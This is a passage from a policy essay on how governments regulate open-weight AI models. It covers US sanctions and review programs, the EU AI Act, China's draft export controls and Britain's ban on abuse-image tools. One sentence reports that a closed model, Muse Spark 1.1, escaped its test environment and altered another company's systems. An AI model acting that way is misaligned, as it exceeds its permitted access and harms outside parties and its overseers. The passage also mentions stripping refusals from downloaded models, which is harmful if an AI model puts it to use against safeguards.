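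Of the two measures under discussion, sanctions could have barred Americans from doing business with Moonshot, while the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, mainly requires a license to send American technology to a listed company. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that listing Chinese developers would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a license. ComplexDiscovery's narrower description fits the list's purpose better, since someone who downloads a model from China isn't exporting anything. A listing might still deter cautious companies from using the model.

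Neither measure followed. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. American institutions were turning to narrower responses, including support for American open-weight models and bans on government purchases of Chinese ones. Anthropic also made Claude harder to distill, for example by stopping users from altering earlier parts of a conversation.

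The theft argument is a poor basis for controlling dangerous models. It would not apply to an equally capable model trained without copying anyone, even though a criminal could use that model just as easily. If Moonshot did copy Claude, a penalty might deter others from doing the same, but it would not make K3 safer.

### Federal review and bills in Congress

No federal law requires developers to have a model tested before release. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary program in which developers give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

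The program apparently leaves out open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media reports, says that the framework the White House showed to companies on August 4 covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models could come under review later if their abilities jump. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says that the White House has no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its wording or learn how large a jump would trigger a review.

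The possibility of later review resembles a 2024 recommendation from the NTIA, a federal agency that advises the president on communications policy. The agency advised the government to collect evidence on open-weight models and compare it with set thresholds before deciding whether to change policy. That approach suits gradual increases in risk better than sudden ones, because a model that crosses a threshold may already be public when officials notice.

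MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that excluding open-weight models from the review makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of its test environment and altered another company's systems, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August framework, publishing the weights would apparently exempt the newer model from a review that a closed version might have to pass.

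Reviewers can remove an open-weight model's refusals before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This addresses the objection, which many people raise, that testing the model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models by distilling or fine-tuning those models. This reply is weak because removing refusals from a downloaded copy is usually much easier, and the developer cannot see it happen.

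MacCarthy adds that the review would have force only if the government banned models that fail it. Opponents say that criminals would download a banned model abroad. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face and run large ones on rented machines, and that American law can reach both. This answer is fairly convincing for a model as large as Kimi K3, but much less so for an image model that runs on a home computer.

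The newest commitments apply to whole companies. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that companies signed on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, so auditors may examine how they decide what to release, but none of these steps forbids a release. The six companies do not include the leading Chinese developers.

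Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. The bill would apply before models are released, when a ban is most effective. But if Reason is right that it would also cover current AI, lawmakers would have to decide what to do about models people already have on their own machines.

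### What the European Union requires of open models

The European Union's AI Act regulates open-weight models directly. It gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties and waives two of them for models released with public weights under a free and open-source license.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Waived | Required |
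| Give information to companies that build on the model | Waived | Required |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | Not required | Required |

A developer loses the waiver if its model poses "systemic risk", which means that it could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate a model itself. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations as:

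6 × (weights used for each token) × (tokens of training text)

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. By this formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations, roughly 1/440 of the threshold. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. University models are therefore usually far below it, but the strongest open-weight models may well exceed it. The Commission has said it is reviewing the threshold.

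Kimi K3's license restricts large companies that resell access, so the model may not count as free and open-source. A company that heavily fine-tunes a model can become its legal provider and take on duties of its own.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw a model from the market. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Investigations of large companies often take years, so four months is too short to tell how strict the Commission will be.

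A developer with money or customers in Europe can still be fined after the weights are public, which gives it a reason to test the model before release. An order to withdraw the model would have much less effect.

### China's draft export controls

China's proposal would apply to open releases at the time when they can still be stopped. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains how the draft would treat different kinds of access:

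- Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt.
- New open-source exports of listed technology would go through a simplified licensing process.
- Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would be subject to the controls.
- Letting foreigners use a model through a website, app or programming interface would not.

China's Ministry of Commerce said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

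Together, the first two provisions would have officials check new releases, since they cannot recall what is already public. How much this restricts openness depends on how officials grant the simplified license. The license will be a formality if they approve nearly every application within days, but if they examine a model's abilities first, it could become the kind of review for open-weight models that the United States has declined to set up.

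In June the United States restricted hosted access to two models, and it exempts published weights. The Chinese draft would do almost the reverse by requiring a license to transfer weights and leaving hosted access alone. The Chinese approach fits the technical facts better, because a developer can later cut off a hosted user but can't recall weights it has transferred. It also suits Chinese companies that want to sell hosted services abroad.

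Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights but had not decided how to balance openness against security. President Xi Jinping's July speech on AI called for both. Open models have spread Chinese technology around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors online life closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests seems a more likely trigger.

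So far, the draft has not ended open releases of strong models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the ministry had announced the draft.

### Britain's ban on one class of tool

Lawmakers can also ban one kind of model without deciding how dangerous open publication is in general. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to create sexual images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offense may not yet be in force.

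Whether the ban covers a tool depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do. It would cover a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on abuse images. It would not cover the original model merely because a criminal could misuse it, so artists and researchers could keep using that model.

Because the offense includes possession, it also applies to copies that are already public. Someone who downloaded such a tool years ago would be breaking the law by keeping it. The police still have to find the copy, but they may do so when they search a suspect's computer for other evidence. They would not have to prove that the suspect had used it.

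The ban made safety testing difficult, because checking whether a model can produce such images might itself be a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection groups run these tests.

The European Union has taken a similar approach to "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures. ComplexDiscovery reports in a separate article that the law that revised the AI Act's deadlines in July 2026 also bans these tools. Such bans are easier to agree on than limits on a general model, because the tools have little legitimate use. They would not work for hacking, where the same model can find flaws for an attacker or a defender.

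### Which laws reach papers and which reach weights

The closer a publication is to a finished tool, the more laws can restrict it.

| Law | Papers | Code | Weights | Hosted or ready-to-use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Exempt once public | Exempt once public, except some encryption and gun files | Apparently exempt once public | Used against Anthropic's hosted models, on disputed grounds |
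| US First Amendment | Strong protection | Protection depends on the court and the code | Unsettled, probably weaker than for code | Depends on what the law restricts |
| EU AI Act | No model duties | No model duties for code alone | Covered, with a partial waiver | Covered |
| China's draft | Exempt if already public | Exempt if already public | Exempt if already public, otherwise simplified licensing for open-source exports | Remote access outside the controls |
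| Britain's offense | Not aimed at research papers | Covered if made for abuse images | Covered if made or adapted for abuse images | Covered if made or adapted for abuse images |

This pattern protects science fairly well, but it leaves the gap that Leahy saw with GPT-3. A government could ban a set of weights and still have no practical way to stop a well-funded group from training a similar model from a paper.

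Laws on how AI is used avoid these distinctions. The June executive order directs American prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI, under existing laws. Fraud is the same crime whether it is committed with a downloaded model, a hosted one or no AI at all. These laws leave researchers free to publish, but they usually apply only after someone has tried to cause harm. They are a poor defense against a rare catastrophe, and against attackers in countries that won't extradite them.

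### Whether national limits only move releases abroad

Opponents of restrictions often argue that limiting open models in one country will only drive them elsewhere. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* adds that broad controls may make it harder to see where models go. Brookings expects bans on Chinese models to invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

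The argument is both that developers would move and that users would switch to models from another country. There is little evidence that developers would move, and a large developer cannot easily relocate its staff, data centers and chip supplies. It is much more plausible that users would switch, since they only have to download a different file.

The effect of a limit then depends on which country imposes it. Raschka estimates that in early December 2026 the strongest American open-weight model was 84 days behind the strongest Chinese one. If the United States alone had banned open releases, attackers could still have downloaded the Chinese model, so the ban would have had almost no effect on the best abilities available to them. If China alone had stopped its releases, the best open-weight model would have been 84 days further behind the closed ones. This is one estimate for one day,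 and a few months' delay may matter a great deal or very little. But it shows that the claim that "limits only move releases abroad" is close to true for the United States at present and less true for China.

The claim also fails for laws that regulate a market. The AI Act applies to a Chinese or American developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. A developer could leave Europe but would lose customers there. MacCarthy wants the United States to use its market in the same way, by making access conditional on passing safety tests. This would put pressure on companies that sell services, but not on volunteers who publish a model for free.

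Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because the largest models need many of them, but controlling chips also affects hospitals and universities and cannot stop people from running small models. In another article, Just Security objects that export controls on the models themselves would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse within the country.

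An agreement between the United States and China would avoid much of the problem, since the two countries produce most of the strongest open-weight models. MacCarthy thinks they could cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, as they already do against child abuse networks and online scams, and in August hoped that safety talks planned for September would be a start. If both countries barred developers from publishing models that fail the same biological test, a user who wanted such a model would have far fewer places to look, even if the countries disagreed about openness in general.
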